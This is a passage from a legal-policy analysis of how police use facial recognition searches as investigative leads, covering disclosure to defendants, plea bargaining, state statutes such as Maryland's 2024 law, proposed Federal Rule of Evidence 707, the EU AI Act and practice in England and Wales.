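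A detective in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, went further and swore in an affidavit that "a credible source" had advised him to look at Quran Reid, whom police suspected of buying luxury purses with stolen credit cards. The source was facial recognition software. Reid lived in Atlanta and said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail in 2022, and his lawyer told him about the software several days into his detention. The case ended after the lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the person in the picture did not. A lawyer who believes an informant named her client has less reason to start by comparing faces.

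Miami's police kept unusually detailed logs. They ran 2,500 searches over four years, and the investigations led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about 1 in 16 of the people arrested had learned that the software was used. The police department said some searches had another purpose, such as finding a known suspect's social media accounts, but did not say how many.

Miami's rate may not hold elsewhere. Departments could choose whether to answer the reporters. The most secretive probably didn't, and they may disclose searches even less often. But the reporters could not reach everyone, and some defendants may have learned of a search from documents outside the public court file.

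Katherine Fernandez Rundle, who heads the county prosecutor's office in Miami, said that in the vast majority of cases police had not told her office about the software either. *Brady* covers evidence that only the police know about, but prosecutors can't hand over a record they don't know exists.

### Whether practice has changed since 2024

Rundle's office responded by telling local police to mention facial recognition in their reports, and said its prosecutors would ask about it. The office would not commit to reviewing the 186 earlier cases, so some of the people convicted in them may still not know that a search was run. Police in Arvada, Colorado, showed The Washington Post that they had disclosed every use of facial recognition since a state law began requiring disclosure in 2022.

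No later study seems to have repeated the newspaper's count, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy. Milwaukee police acknowledged in April 2025 that they had obtained searches through other agencies for two or three years without a written policy. Blake (2026) reported in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee’s criminal justice* that they banned the practice in February 2026, but that older cases are still in the courts. The ACLU of Wisconsin read police reports from more than a dozen cases in which police said they had used the software, and many of the reports did not mention it.

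Milwaukee's prosecutors say they give the defence whatever they receive about a search. In one 2021 case, they handed over all of the roughly five candidates the search returned. But the chief deputy district attorney told Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service that police sometimes don't share early leads with prosecutors at first. He said the details go into the reports once police have corroborated a lead, which appears to conflict with the reports the ACLU read. Some defendants in those cases may still have learned of the search in another way.

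The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in New York, complained in *Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) that police were breaking their own rules. The city's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that police largely complied with a law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies. But it found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. A published policy shows that police have the software, but a defendant still has to find out whether they used it in her case.

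### What defence lawyers describe

Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people for *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) between December 2022 and August 2023. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were technologists, a scientist and a legal expert who work with them. The interviews covered several kinds of forensic software, including programs that interpret DNA mixtures and programs that detect gunshots.

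Five participants thought police were deliberately hiding face searches. One said police presented a second version of the investigation in which "you wouldn't understand how they got from no suspect to suspect". Another said police would mention only the eyewitness identification. The lawyer then knows that a witness picked her client from a photo array, but not why police included his photograph.

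Knowing about the search did not always help the defence. Five participants described cases in which they believed police had relied heavily on a match to make an arrest, although police said they had used it only for "investigative purposes". Because of that label, the lawyers could not get an admissibility hearing. One lawyer had asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative searches, but most of the judges had refused.

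These interviews can't show how often any of this happens. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through a defence lawyers' mailing list and their own contacts, which may have favoured people with bad experiences to report. They did not interview police, prosecutors or judges, who might have explained some of the omissions differently. Some lawyers spoke only in general terms because of confidentiality. But police departments' records support the lawyers' main complaint about undisclosed searches.

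### Records that police did not keep

One public defender told Jin and Salehi that police had to save only a screenshot of the first eight results, although the system returned about 200. The screenshot would show who ranked first but not how far down the list the analyst looked, and it would leave out a defendant who ranked ninth, as Robert Williams did in Michigan.

Garvie wrote in 2023 that few agencies, if any, had rules for keeping the records of a search. Even a court order may therefore produce nothing, as happened with much of the material in *State v. Miles*. Police can't reliably recreate a lost list of search results by searching again, because the company may have updated the software and the database will have gained and lost photographs.

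Garvie points out that missing records can help a defendant, since prosecutors who can't obey a disclosure order may drop the case or offer a better deal. This helps only if the defence lawyer already knows about the search and the judge is willing to penalise the prosecution.

### Guilty pleas and *United States v. Ruiz*

Most defendants plead guilty before a judge decides any dispute about the search. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas produced 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions.

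The Constitution gives a defendant only limited rights to information before a plea. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), immigration agents found 30 kilograms of marijuana in Angela Ruiz's luggage, and prosecutors offered to recommend a shorter sentence if she pleaded guilty quickly and waived her right to evidence that could impeach witnesses. She refused, lost the offer, and eventually pleaded guilty without a deal. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a plea. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that such evidence bears on the fairness of a trial, which a defendant gives up by pleading guilty, and that early disclosure could expose informants and disrupt investigations.

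The offer promised Ruiz any information showing that she was innocent. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires that disclosure, and federal appeals courts have since disagreed on the question.

*Ruiz* matters because the records of a face search are often most useful for impeachment. A blurred probe image, or a close lookalike on the candidate list, gives the defence a reason to doubt the witness who picked the defendant. Garvie argues that the same records can also point to someone else's guilt, but a place on a candidate list is weak evidence of that. Under *Ruiz*, a prosecutor can therefore plausibly say that the Constitution lets her take a guilty plea without disclosing the search. State discovery rules may still require her to disclose it before the plea. Breyer's concern about protecting informants hardly applies when the source is software.

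An innocent defendant may still accept a plea deal without seeing the list, because he has to guess how likely a jury is to believe the witness. If he doesn't know that software chose him for his resemblance to the culprit, he may think a confident stranger's identification is stronger evidence than it is. And if he is in jail, waiting for the records may mean more time there than pleading guilty, as it would have for Francisco Arteaga.

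Several of the lawyers whom Jin and Salehi interviewed said that when the defence was close to mounting a serious challenge, prosecutors or software companies withdrew evidence, or prosecutors offered a better deal. The lawyers had mixed feelings about this because they had to do what was best for their client, but the next client would learn nothing from the case. Withdrawal is probably more common with DNA software, because prosecutors offer its results at trial. They usually don't offer a match from an investigative search as evidence, so they have nothing to withdraw, and the dispute is more likely to end with a plea offer.

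### Why so few appeals courts have ruled

Suppose police arrest 1,000 people after face searches. If disclosure is as rare as it was in Miami, about 60 will learn of the search. If one in twenty of those goes to trial, there will be three trials, and a defendant who is acquitted has nothing to appeal. The numbers will vary from place to place, and knowing about the search may change who goes to trial. Still, the small number of trials in which the defendant knows of the search helps explain why Rouse found only three appellate decisions on police face searches in 24 years.

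A guilty plea usually ends the chance to appeal a judge's refusal to order discovery. A defendant generally needs the court's permission to appeal before trial. LexBlog's *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) notes that Arteaga obtained it. Willie Lynch could appeal because a jury had convicted him. In *Miles*, the prosecutors appealed.

Even a ruling for the defence may not lead to a useful precedent. Kaitlin Jackson, a defence lawyer, wrote in The Champion, NACDL's magazine, that prosecutors had sometimes dropped the case or made a new plea offer after such rulings. The shortage of appellate rulings is therefore weak evidence that judges have examined these searches and found them sound.

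### Why police and prosecutors stay silent

Some departments told The Washington Post that they have no duty to disclose a match because they never arrest anyone on a match alone. A Pflugerville spokeswoman said officers use many tools and databases and don't list each one in a report. It is reasonable to leave out a routine check of a car's registration, but an officer normally explains how she came to suspect someone, and mentioning a face search would take only one sentence.

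The police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to its search results: "Please do not document this investigative lead." Its operations deputy chief, Ryan Gallagher, said that Florida's public disclosure laws exempt investigative techniques, and that the department would reveal the search if someone asked about it in a criminal case. But an exemption from public disclosure does not determine what prosecutors must disclose to a defendant, and a defendant is unlikely to ask about a search that the officer left out of the report.

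Cassie Granos, a public defender in Minnesota, suspects that police want to avoid litigation over the software's reliability. This is a guess, but it would explain the Coral Springs message. Local bans give some officers another reason to hide searches. Austin and San Francisco prohibited police from using facial recognition, and officers there covertly asked neighbouring agencies to run searches for them.

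The main argument against disclosing a search is that a lead adds nothing to the proof. Milwaukee's deputy district attorney, Matthew Torbenson, told Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service that errors would worry him more if police used the software to identify a suspect directly. In the 2021 case he described, the suspect's former spouse also identified him, which was a better check on the match than a stranger's choice from a photo array would have been. If police don't disclose the search, they alone decide whether the match was only a lead, and the defence can't challenge that judgment.

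### Spotting a hidden search

Wisconsin trains its public defenders to look for phrases such as "investigative lead". Garvie adds that police may name only the company or database. None of the signs below proves that police ran a face search.

| What the police report contains | What may have happened | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Investigative means" or "investigative databases" | Police ran a face search and left out the details | They looked up a name or a car |
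| "A credible source" | Software supplied the name | An informant did |
| "Investigative lead" | An officer repeated the label on the search results | Police received an ordinary tip |
| A company's name with no explanation | The company supplied the face search | It supplied some other tool |
| A photo array, but no reason for including the defendant | The search produced his photograph | A detective knew him from an earlier case |

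Jackson's guide in The Champion suggests four questions:

1. Could the defence plausibly be that police have the wrong person? An arrest days or weeks after the crime makes a search more likely.
2. Is it unclear why police first suspected the client?
3. Is there a photograph or video of the incident?
4. Does the identification come from someone who doesn't know the client well?

If the answer to all four is yes, she advises asking the prosecutor whether a search was run, then filing a discovery demand, and then asking the judge to compel an answer. The questions are meant to find cases worth fighting, so they will miss some searches. In Tybear Miles's case, the answer to the fourth is no because his sister identified him, but New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered disclosure anyway.

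A lawyer in New York can also check whether her client has an old arrest photograph, since NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) says the department searches arrest and parole photographs. Even if there isn't one, another agency may have run a search, as the Department of Homeland Security did in Muhammad Shah's case.

### Requests and motions

Garvie suggests that defence lawyers consider a discovery motion whenever identity is in dispute and there is a picture of the culprit. Prosecutors then have to produce the records or deny that police ran a search. NACDL's *Omnibus Tech Discovery Checklist* (2026) offers a list that lawyers can file at the start of every case, even if they don't know what technology police used. *Discovery Template for AI and Surveillance Technology Evidence* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a similar template from the Innocence Project.

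Blanket requests will annoy prosecutors, and a judge may reject a long list with no clear connection to the case. A short question about whether anyone ran a face search is harder to object to, especially if the prosecutor has to ask the police and any outside agency that helped them. Unless she asks them, she may honestly answer no because nobody told her about a search.

Timing also matters because some systems delete data automatically. The ACLU of Massachusetts has published a toolkit, introduced by Epstein and Herrmann, with model motions asking judges to order police and companies to preserve their records. It also includes a discovery motion for cases where the lawyer doesn't yet know which technology police used.

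Once a lawyer has confirmed the search, she can ask for records and also move to suppress identification testimony. Jackson's *Notice of Motion to Supress Identification Testimony* describes a New York case about stolen socks. More than two weeks after the theft, a detective submitted stills from the shop's video for a face search. An officer then texted the resulting mugshot to the shop's security guard and asked whether this was the man. The guard replied, "That's the guy." Police held no line-up and showed him no other photographs.

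The motion asks the judge to exclude the guard's identification, or at least to hold a hearing on it, because showing a witness a single photograph is suggestive. It also demands the other candidates and their scores. Most ambitiously, it asks for a hearing on the software's reliability, even though prosecutors don't plan to mention the match. If the software proved unreliable, the judge would exclude the identification it had led to.

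For that request, Jackson relies on *People v. Hughes* (1983), in which a rape victim named her attacker only after police had her hypnotised. New York's highest court barred testimony about what she remembered after hypnosis, although prosecutors said she was an ordinary witness and they were offering no scientific evidence. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because hypnosis can alter a witness's memory directly, while a face search determines whose photograph she sees. The *Hughes* court also accepted hypnosis as a way of finding leads to other evidence, and prosecutors can quote that passage in reply.

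Some judges have granted hearings without going as far as Jackson asks. Garvie cites *People v. Gomez* (2022), in which New York police sent a video of the crime to an officer who had arrested the man the search had found. The judge ordered a hearing on whether that was unduly suggestive, even though police had used the match only as a lead. In *United States v. Turner* (2022), a federal court in New Jersey granted a reliability hearing on the whole identification procedure after the defence pointed to image editing, cognitive bias and human error in face searches.

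## What statutes in the United States and Europe say about leads and evidence

A 2024 Maryland statute requires prosecutors to tell the defence whether police ran a face search, so defence lawyers there shouldn't have to search police reports for phrases like "investigative lead". Several other states have passed laws on police face searches since 2020. The rules are of four main kinds: bans on using a match at trial, sole-basis rules (which stop police from relying on a match alone for an arrest or a warrant), duties to tell the defence, and duties to keep records. Most of these laws treat a match as a lead, but they differ on the consequences. Some rules that protect defendants from a match also make it harder for them to examine one.

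### Maryland's 2024 law

Maryland has rules of all four kinds, set out in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2024. The results of a face search "may not be introduced in a criminal proceeding", except to help establish probable cause or "positive identification" when police apply for a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies continuing with a charge. Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Criminal Procedure § 2-502* (2026) has the same wording. The phrase "positive identification" is odd, because the law otherwise treats a match as a lead.

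Even at those two stages, a match can't be the sole basis for probable cause. It needs support from "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". The literal reading is that the other evidence must be enough by itself, so the match adds nothing. A judge might instead require only that the match and the other evidence together reach probable cause. The literal reading protects suspects far better, but it makes the exception for warrants nearly pointless, so prosecutors will probably argue that the legislature can't have meant it.

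The statute doesn't define "independently", so its meaning is open to argument. Suppose a witness picks the suspect from a photo array that police built around the match. The defence can say her choice isn't independent because police obtained it through the search. Prosecutors can answer that her memory of the crime existed before anyone ran the search, much as the Supreme Court reasoned about the robbery victim in *Crews*. If the purpose of the rule is to catch mistakes, the defence has the better argument, because both the software and the witness are likely to pick an innocent look-alike.

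Maryland prosecutors must tell the defence whether police used facial recognition in the investigation, and must disclose the name of each system, the databases searched and all the results "that led to further investigative action" (Counsel Stack, *Md. Code Ann., Criminal Procedure § 2-504*, 2026). The results requirement covers the candidate whom detectives pursued, but not those the analyst reviewed but did not select. It would not have given Willie Lynch the photographs of the other four men. The statute also does not mention the probe image, any edits, the scores or the analyst's training, most of which *State v. Miles* requires in New Jersey. Maryland's general discovery rules or *Brady* may still cover some of them.

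The disclosure duty, or at least the principle behind it, has already mattered in one appeal. In August 2025 the Appellate Court of Maryland held in *Johnson v. State* that a trial court had abused its discretion by refusing to dismiss a case after prosecutors failed to disclose a face search in time. The Public Justice Center's *Failing to disclose use of facial recognition technology in criminal cases* (2025) describes the ruling as reaffirming *Brady*. Dismissal is the most severe remedy, so Maryland prosecutors now have a good reason to ask police about searches early.

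### Which searches Maryland allows

Maryland's limit on the crimes that police may investigate with facial recognition would have helped most of the defendants discussed so far. Police may use the technology only for listed crimes, including crimes of violence, human trafficking, child abuse, stalking and certain weapons offences, or for a crime that poses "a substantial and ongoing threat" to public safety or national security. If a search breaks this limit, the State may not introduce the result, or any evidence derived from it, for any purpose. As an exception, derived evidence may be used to support a warrant or at a preliminary hearing if one of the ordinary exceptions to the exclusionary rule applies, such as an officer's honest reliance on a warrant. The exception doesn't appear to extend to trial.

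Lynch's case involved the sale of $50 worth of crack cocaine. The only drug offence on Maryland's list is importing fentanyl or something similar, so the search would have been unlawful in Maryland unless a court accepted that one small sale was a substantial and ongoing threat. The officers identified him after the analyst sent them his photograph, so his lawyer could have argued that the identification was derived from the search. The shop theft for which Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and the fraudulent cheque in *Osorio v. Kilmer* don't seem to be on the list either.

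Limiting searches to serious crimes makes sense as a way to protect privacy, but it makes less sense as a way to prevent wrongful convictions, because it still allows the technology in murder and robbery cases, where a mistake does the most harm to an innocent defendant. The legislature presumably thought that solving those crimes was worth the risk. It may face pressure to allow more searches. A 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly would let police run searches on images from cameras fixed to the outside of homes when investigating certain crimes.

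Other limits address mistakes more directly. Police may not search with a sketch, and they may not tell a witness before a photo array that software picked out the suspect. The second rule should stop the witness from deferring to the software, but the witness may still choose the suspect because he looks like the culprit. A trained person must also "independently" verify every result before police use it, but the experiments with passport officers and specialist examiners showed that trained people still make many mistakes with look-alikes.

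That verification rule applied from October 2024, but the state had until 30 June 2026 to develop the required training. If nobody had completed the training in those 21 months, a defence lawyer could argue that every search in that period was unlawful and that its results, and everything derived from them, are inadmissible. Prosecutors would reply that the legislature can't have meant to stop all searches until the training was ready, especially since it wrote rules for running them. The defence's reading is more literal, but a judge may well be reluctant to adopt it.

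The exclusion rule covers only breaches of these limits on searching. It doesn't apply when an officer relies on a match alone for a warrant, or when a prosecutor fails to disclose a search. In those cases the defence must seek a remedy under the ordinary law, as Johnson did.

Each agency must audit its use every year, keep the audit materials for at least three years, and give them to the public defender on request. It must also publish the number of searches, the types of crime, and the number of matches that police pursued. The public defender might use the audit to find searches that prosecutors never disclosed. But the law doesn't expressly require agencies to save the whole candidate list from every search, and three years may be too short for someone who challenges a conviction much later. Anyone may sue an agency to make it comply, though the provision doesn't mention damages.

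### What a ban on trial use takes away

Maryland's ban on facial recognition evidence at trial protects defendants from jurors who might treat a match like a fingerprint. Without the ban, jurors would usually hear that a computer had searched millions of faces and found the defendant, which sounds much more impressive than a resemblance. Keeping this from them is sensible when the picture is poor.

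But a court holds an admissibility hearing only when somebody offers evidence. In most states a prosecutor may eventually offer a match from a good photograph, and a judge will then have to hear experts and rule on the method. That can't happen in Maryland, which bans matches as evidence at trial. Maryland still allows them in warrant applications and at preliminary hearings, but judges don't normally apply the rules on expert evidence or test a match's reliability at either stage.

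The loss is limited because prosecutors elsewhere rarely offer a match as evidence. Courts could also make up for it without admitting the match. The federal court in *Turner* granted a reliability hearing on the whole identification procedure, including the face search, and nothing in Maryland's ban clearly prevents a judge there from doing the same before a witness testifies.

The ban's effect on the defence may be more serious. The rule against introducing results applies to everyone, whereas the exclusion rule for unlawful searches applies only to evidence introduced "by the State". This difference suggests that the legislature meant the ban to bind the defence too. A prosecutor could therefore object if a defence lawyer tried to show the jury that the software had ranked another man above her client. The lawyer would have a good constitutional argument for admitting the ranking, but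 she would have to win it before the jury could see the evidence. In *Holmes v. South Carolina* (2006), the Supreme Court struck down a state rule that kept out evidence of someone else's guilt whenever the prosecution's forensic case was strong.

Virginia's 2022 law made a match "admissible as exculpatory evidence", which is a better rule than Maryland's if the aim is to protect defendants. *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026) suggests that Maryland's principles on admissibility may be persuasive well outside the state. A legislature that copies them should probably add Virginia's exception.

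### Other state laws

The table compares the main provisions of five state laws as their legislatures passed them.

| State | At trial | Arrests and warrants | Telling the defence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (2024) | Results barred | A match needs other evidence, independently obtained | Systems, databases, and results that police pursued | Annual audits and public reports |
| Washington (2020) | No general ban | A match can't be the sole basis for probable cause | That police used the software on the defendant, before trial | Enough to allow audits and public reporting |
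| Colorado (2022) | No general ban | Same as Washington | Same as Washington | Same as Washington |
| Virginia (2022) | Defence may use a match | A match can't go in a warrant affidavit to show probable cause | No separate duty | Enough for discovery and later appeals, with a history of searches |
| Maine (2021) | Unlawfully obtained results barred | A match without other evidence is not probable cause | No separate duty | Logs of requests |

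Of the three states that require disclosure, Washington and Colorado require the least detail. Prosecutors or police must reveal "in a timely manner" before trial that they used facial recognition on the defendant. This rule would have told most of the people arrested in Miami that police had used it on them, which they never learned. But it doesn't give the defence a list of candidates or scores, and "before trial" is a poor deadline when nearly everyone pleads guilty. If a defendant pleads guilty first, a prosecutor could argue that she had meant to disclose the search in the week before trial. Maryland requires disclosure on the ordinary discovery timetable, which should usually be earlier.

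Washington's law also prohibits police from substantially editing a probe image in ways the software company did not intend. That would rule out pasting another person's eyes onto a face, as New York's analysts did, unless the company recommends it.

Virginia's rule for warrants looks the strictest, but it can hide the facial recognition search from the judge. An officer may not put the match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, so he needs enough other evidence to persuade the judge. Suppose the only other evidence is that a witness picked the suspect from a photo array. The officer describes her choice and leaves out the match, as the statute requires. The judge sees what looks like an ordinary eyewitness identification and doesn't know that police found the suspect with software that searches for similar faces.

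In *State v. Tolbert* the defence could complain that Detective Legg had left the facial recognition search out of his affidavit. In Virginia, an officer facing the same complaint would answer that the law required the omission. A careful judge might respond that the statute only bars officers from using a match to support probable cause, so they can still mention it to explain why a witness's choice deserves less weight, though it would be better if the statute said so.

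Virginia also set a minimum standard for software, which none of the other four states did in the same way. A program must find the right person at least 98 per cent of the time on a relevant set of images in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This excludes old and inaccurate programs, but it doesn't cover searches for people who aren't in the database.

Utah's and Massachusetts's statutes mainly regulate who may run a search and why. Under Utah's 2021 law, an officer who wants the state to run a search must ask in writing, describe the crime, and give facts showing a fair probability that the person in the picture is connected with it. The crime must be a felony, a violent crime or a threat to someone's life. Massachusetts generally requires a court order, which a judge can grant if there are reasonable grounds to think the result will be relevant to a criminal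 investigation. Montana's 2023 law goes further and generally requires a warrant.

These laws protect privacy, but like any warrant requirement, they would rarely prevent a mistaken match. Massachusetts requires agencies to document and report their searches, so a defence lawyer should at least have a record to request. A state commission recommended in 2022 that defendants also receive notice.

### How much corroboration is enough

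Washington's sole-basis rule lets police combine a match with lawfully obtained "other information and evidence", but sets no minimum strength for that evidence. An officer might satisfy the rule just by finding that the matched man lived in the same city as the culprit. Alabama passed a similar rule in 2022, with the same weakness.

The officer would still need probable cause. The sole-basis rule adds to that standard, so a judge could accept that the rule was satisfied and still find the evidence too weak. But a stranger's choice from a photo array will often satisfy both requirements, even if the suspect is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

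Maine's wording gives the defence a small advantage over Washington's because it defines what a match can establish in law, while Washington's restricts what police agencies may do. If a Maine officer arrests someone on a match alone, a judge can hold that there was no probable cause, and the usual remedies follow. In Washington, the defendant has to persuade the judge that breaking a rule for police makes the arrest invalid.

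That could be difficult in a federal court. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), officers arrested a man for driving on a suspended licence when state law told them to issue a summons instead. The Supreme Court held that the arrest was constitutional because the officers had probable cause, whatever state law required. A defendant who relies only on a state's sole-basis rule therefore needs a remedy from that state's law. The need for a state remedy matters less if courts follow *Osorio*, which applied much the same limit under the Constitution.

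The June 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit sets the clearest rules on photo line-ups. Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a witness's choice from a photo line-up. They also agreed not to show a witness the suspect in a line-up unless they had independent and reliable evidence connecting him with the crime.

The order of these steps matters because seeing the suspect's photograph may change the witness's memory. Most departments show the witness a photo array first and look for other evidence afterwards, if at all. The Detroit rule requires police to find evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance before they involve the witness. The rule would probably have prevented Porcha Woodruff's arrest, since nothing in the court's account connected her with the carjacking before the victim saw her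 picture.

The rule can stop police from acting on a correct match. In *Arteaga*, detectives had a face on a video and a witness who had stood close to the robber, but they may have had no phone records or fingerprints to look for. Detroit's police could not have held an array on those facts, so if the match was right, the robber would have gone free. But detectives can usually check an alibi, an address or a phone before showing anyone a photograph, and when there is no such evidence at all, a mistaken match is very hard to detect.

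The settlement also covers only one police department, and the court kept the power to enforce it for only four years. A defendant arrested in breach of it can cite the rule when cross-examining the detective, but he was not a party to the lawsuit and can't count on a judge to exclude evidence because of the breach. The settlement did provide for an audit of cases since 2017 in which Detroit police used a face search to get an arrest warrant. The audit could help people who never learned of the search, and most of the state laws offer them nothing comparable.

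### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Federal judges have been working on a rule for evidence produced by machines. Under the text Law360 published, a party offering such evidence without an expert would have to show that it meets the reliability standards Rule 702 sets for experts. Basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

The committee that oversees the federal rules approved the proposal for public comment on 10 June 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, thought the rule was too broad. The advisory committee noted "greater overall concerns" in May 2026, and in early June the overseeing committee sent the rule back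 for revision and more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes the gap the rule would have filled. Existing rules require experts to show that their tools are reliable, but Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely stops an ordinary police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. An officer who told the jury that facial recognition had identified the defendant would raise the same problem. Bellin proposes using hearsay law, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court.

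Neither approach would have covered a match used only as a lead. Rule 707 would have applied only when a party offered the machine's output as evidence, not when a prosecutor called the eyewitness and left out the search. Federal evidence rules, other than those on privilege, also don't apply when a judge issues a warrant, when a grand jury decides whether to indict, or at a preliminary hearing. Rule 707 might even have given prosecutors another reason to keep matches out of trials, because they would have had to prove that any match they offered was reliable.

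Rule 707 governs admissibility, and its drafters wrote it to protect juries. A defendant who wants to examine an investigative search needs a discovery rule.

### Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates police face searches as one use of "post-remote biometric identification". The term covers systems that identify people remotely from recorded material, such as security video, rather than live video. Article 26(10) requires police to get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review, when they use such a system to look for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime. They may ask beforehand or within 48 hours of starting. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search.

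Under an important exception, police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exception seems to cover nearly every search in the American cases above. A detective who tries to identify an unknown burglar from a video is making an initial identification, and the video is a verifiable fact linked to the burglary. The detective would need authorisation if he already knew the suspect and wanted to search hours of footage from railway stations to find out where the man had been.

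This distinction makes sense for privacy but has little to do with accuracy. The searches that the article exempts carry the greatest risk of naming the wrong person.

Two other parts of the article do apply to those searches. Police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of the system. An arrest surely has such an effect, so this is a European sole-basis rule. Putting someone in a photo array probably doesn't. The article doesn't specify whether the witness's choice from the array then counts as a second basis. Police must also document each use in the case file, whatever its purpose.

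The word "solely" is the hardest to apply, because an officer who looks at the match, thinks the faces are alike and makes an arrest will say that he relied on his own judgment. Some authority in data protection law supports a stricter reading. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though a person at the bank made the final choice. A defence lawyer could argue that an officer who merely agrees with the software also draws strongly on it. However, the court was interpreting a different law, and it is uncertain whether it would extend this reasoning to police.

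Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, though both would be comparing the same two faces. EU or national law can exempt police from this requirement where it would be disproportionate.

The AI Act doesn't itself give defendants a right to see the search. They would rely on a 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings, which entitles the defence to the material evidence the authorities hold, for or against the suspect. Since police must record each use in the case file, a European defendant should have a better chance of finding out about a search than an American defendant in a state with no disclosure statute. National law determines how much of the candidate list the European defendant would see.

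Article 26(10) was due to bind police from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. Police already have to follow a 2016 directive on data protection in policing, which generally forbids decisions that seriously affect someone and are based only on automated processing, unless a law with safeguards allows them.

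### Intelligence and evidence in England and Wales

British police call the result of a face search intelligence, their term for a lead, rather than evidence. Officers are supposed to make further enquiries before acting on it. They usually search the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. An operator checks the results before passing a match to the investigating officer.

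No statute sets out this rule, and the word "intelligence" has limited legal effect. An officer in England and Wales can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion if the arrest is necessary, and that suspicion can rest on information that would be inadmissible at trial. A court could therefore find that a match from a clear picture was enough for an arrest, even if the officer broke police guidance by making no other enquiries. Britain has no equivalent of Maine's law that would prevent such an arrest.

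Wilding and Booth report, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, that Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary about 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage, who Choudhury said looked ten years younger. Police held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2 a.m. He is claiming damages. Police could have checked where he had been on the day of the burglary before arresting him, which might have avoided the arrest.

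### The inspectors' report

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, reported on how they use facial recognition searches. The government had requested the inspection after tests found bias in the software, as *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* explains.

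Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) searches recorded images. UK police inspectors found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some didn't always make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred images and images containing several faces.

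These findings count against relying on a label alone. The British rule is simple, and police leaders have promoted it for years, yet some of those supposed to follow it had never learned it. American departments print similar warnings on their search results, and The Washington Post found officers ignoring those too. But the inspectors wrote only of "some" and "a small number", so it is unclear how often this happens, and most investigators may know the rule.

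Even a small share could affect many people, because searches are so common. CaraComp gives the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 per cent, or about 215,000, returned at least one possible match. The rest returned nobody, so either the software applies a minimum score or operators reject weak candidates. In that respect the British system is safer than an American search that always produces a list. The figure doesn't show how many of the possible matches were right.

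### Disclosure of unused material

British prosecutors must disclose more than *Brady* requires. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, they must give the defence any unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or helping the accused. The defendant doesn't have to show that the material would probably have changed the verdict. A blurred probe image or a candidate ranked above the defendant could easily meet this test when the only other evidence is a stranger's identification. Lynch would have had a much better claim to the other four photographs under this test.

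The prosecution also gives the defence a schedule, a list describing the unused material that isn't sensitive. If the schedule includes the face search, the defence lawyer learns that police ran one, even if the prosecutor thinks the records wouldn't help the defence. The defence lawyer can then explain in a defence statement why she needs the records, and ask the judge to order disclosure if the prosecutor refuses. This two-stage system resembles the one in *Miles*, except that the first stage may give her only a description.

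If police class a facial recognition match as intelligence, the defence may not learn of it. Police list sensitive material on a separate schedule that the defence doesn't see, and they often treat intelligence as sensitive to protect informants or secret methods. A routine search of custody photographs has no informant to protect, and police talk openly about using the technology, so they should rarely be able to justify listing the search as sensitive. A defence lawyer should still ask whether police ran a search if the schedule they receive doesn't mention one.

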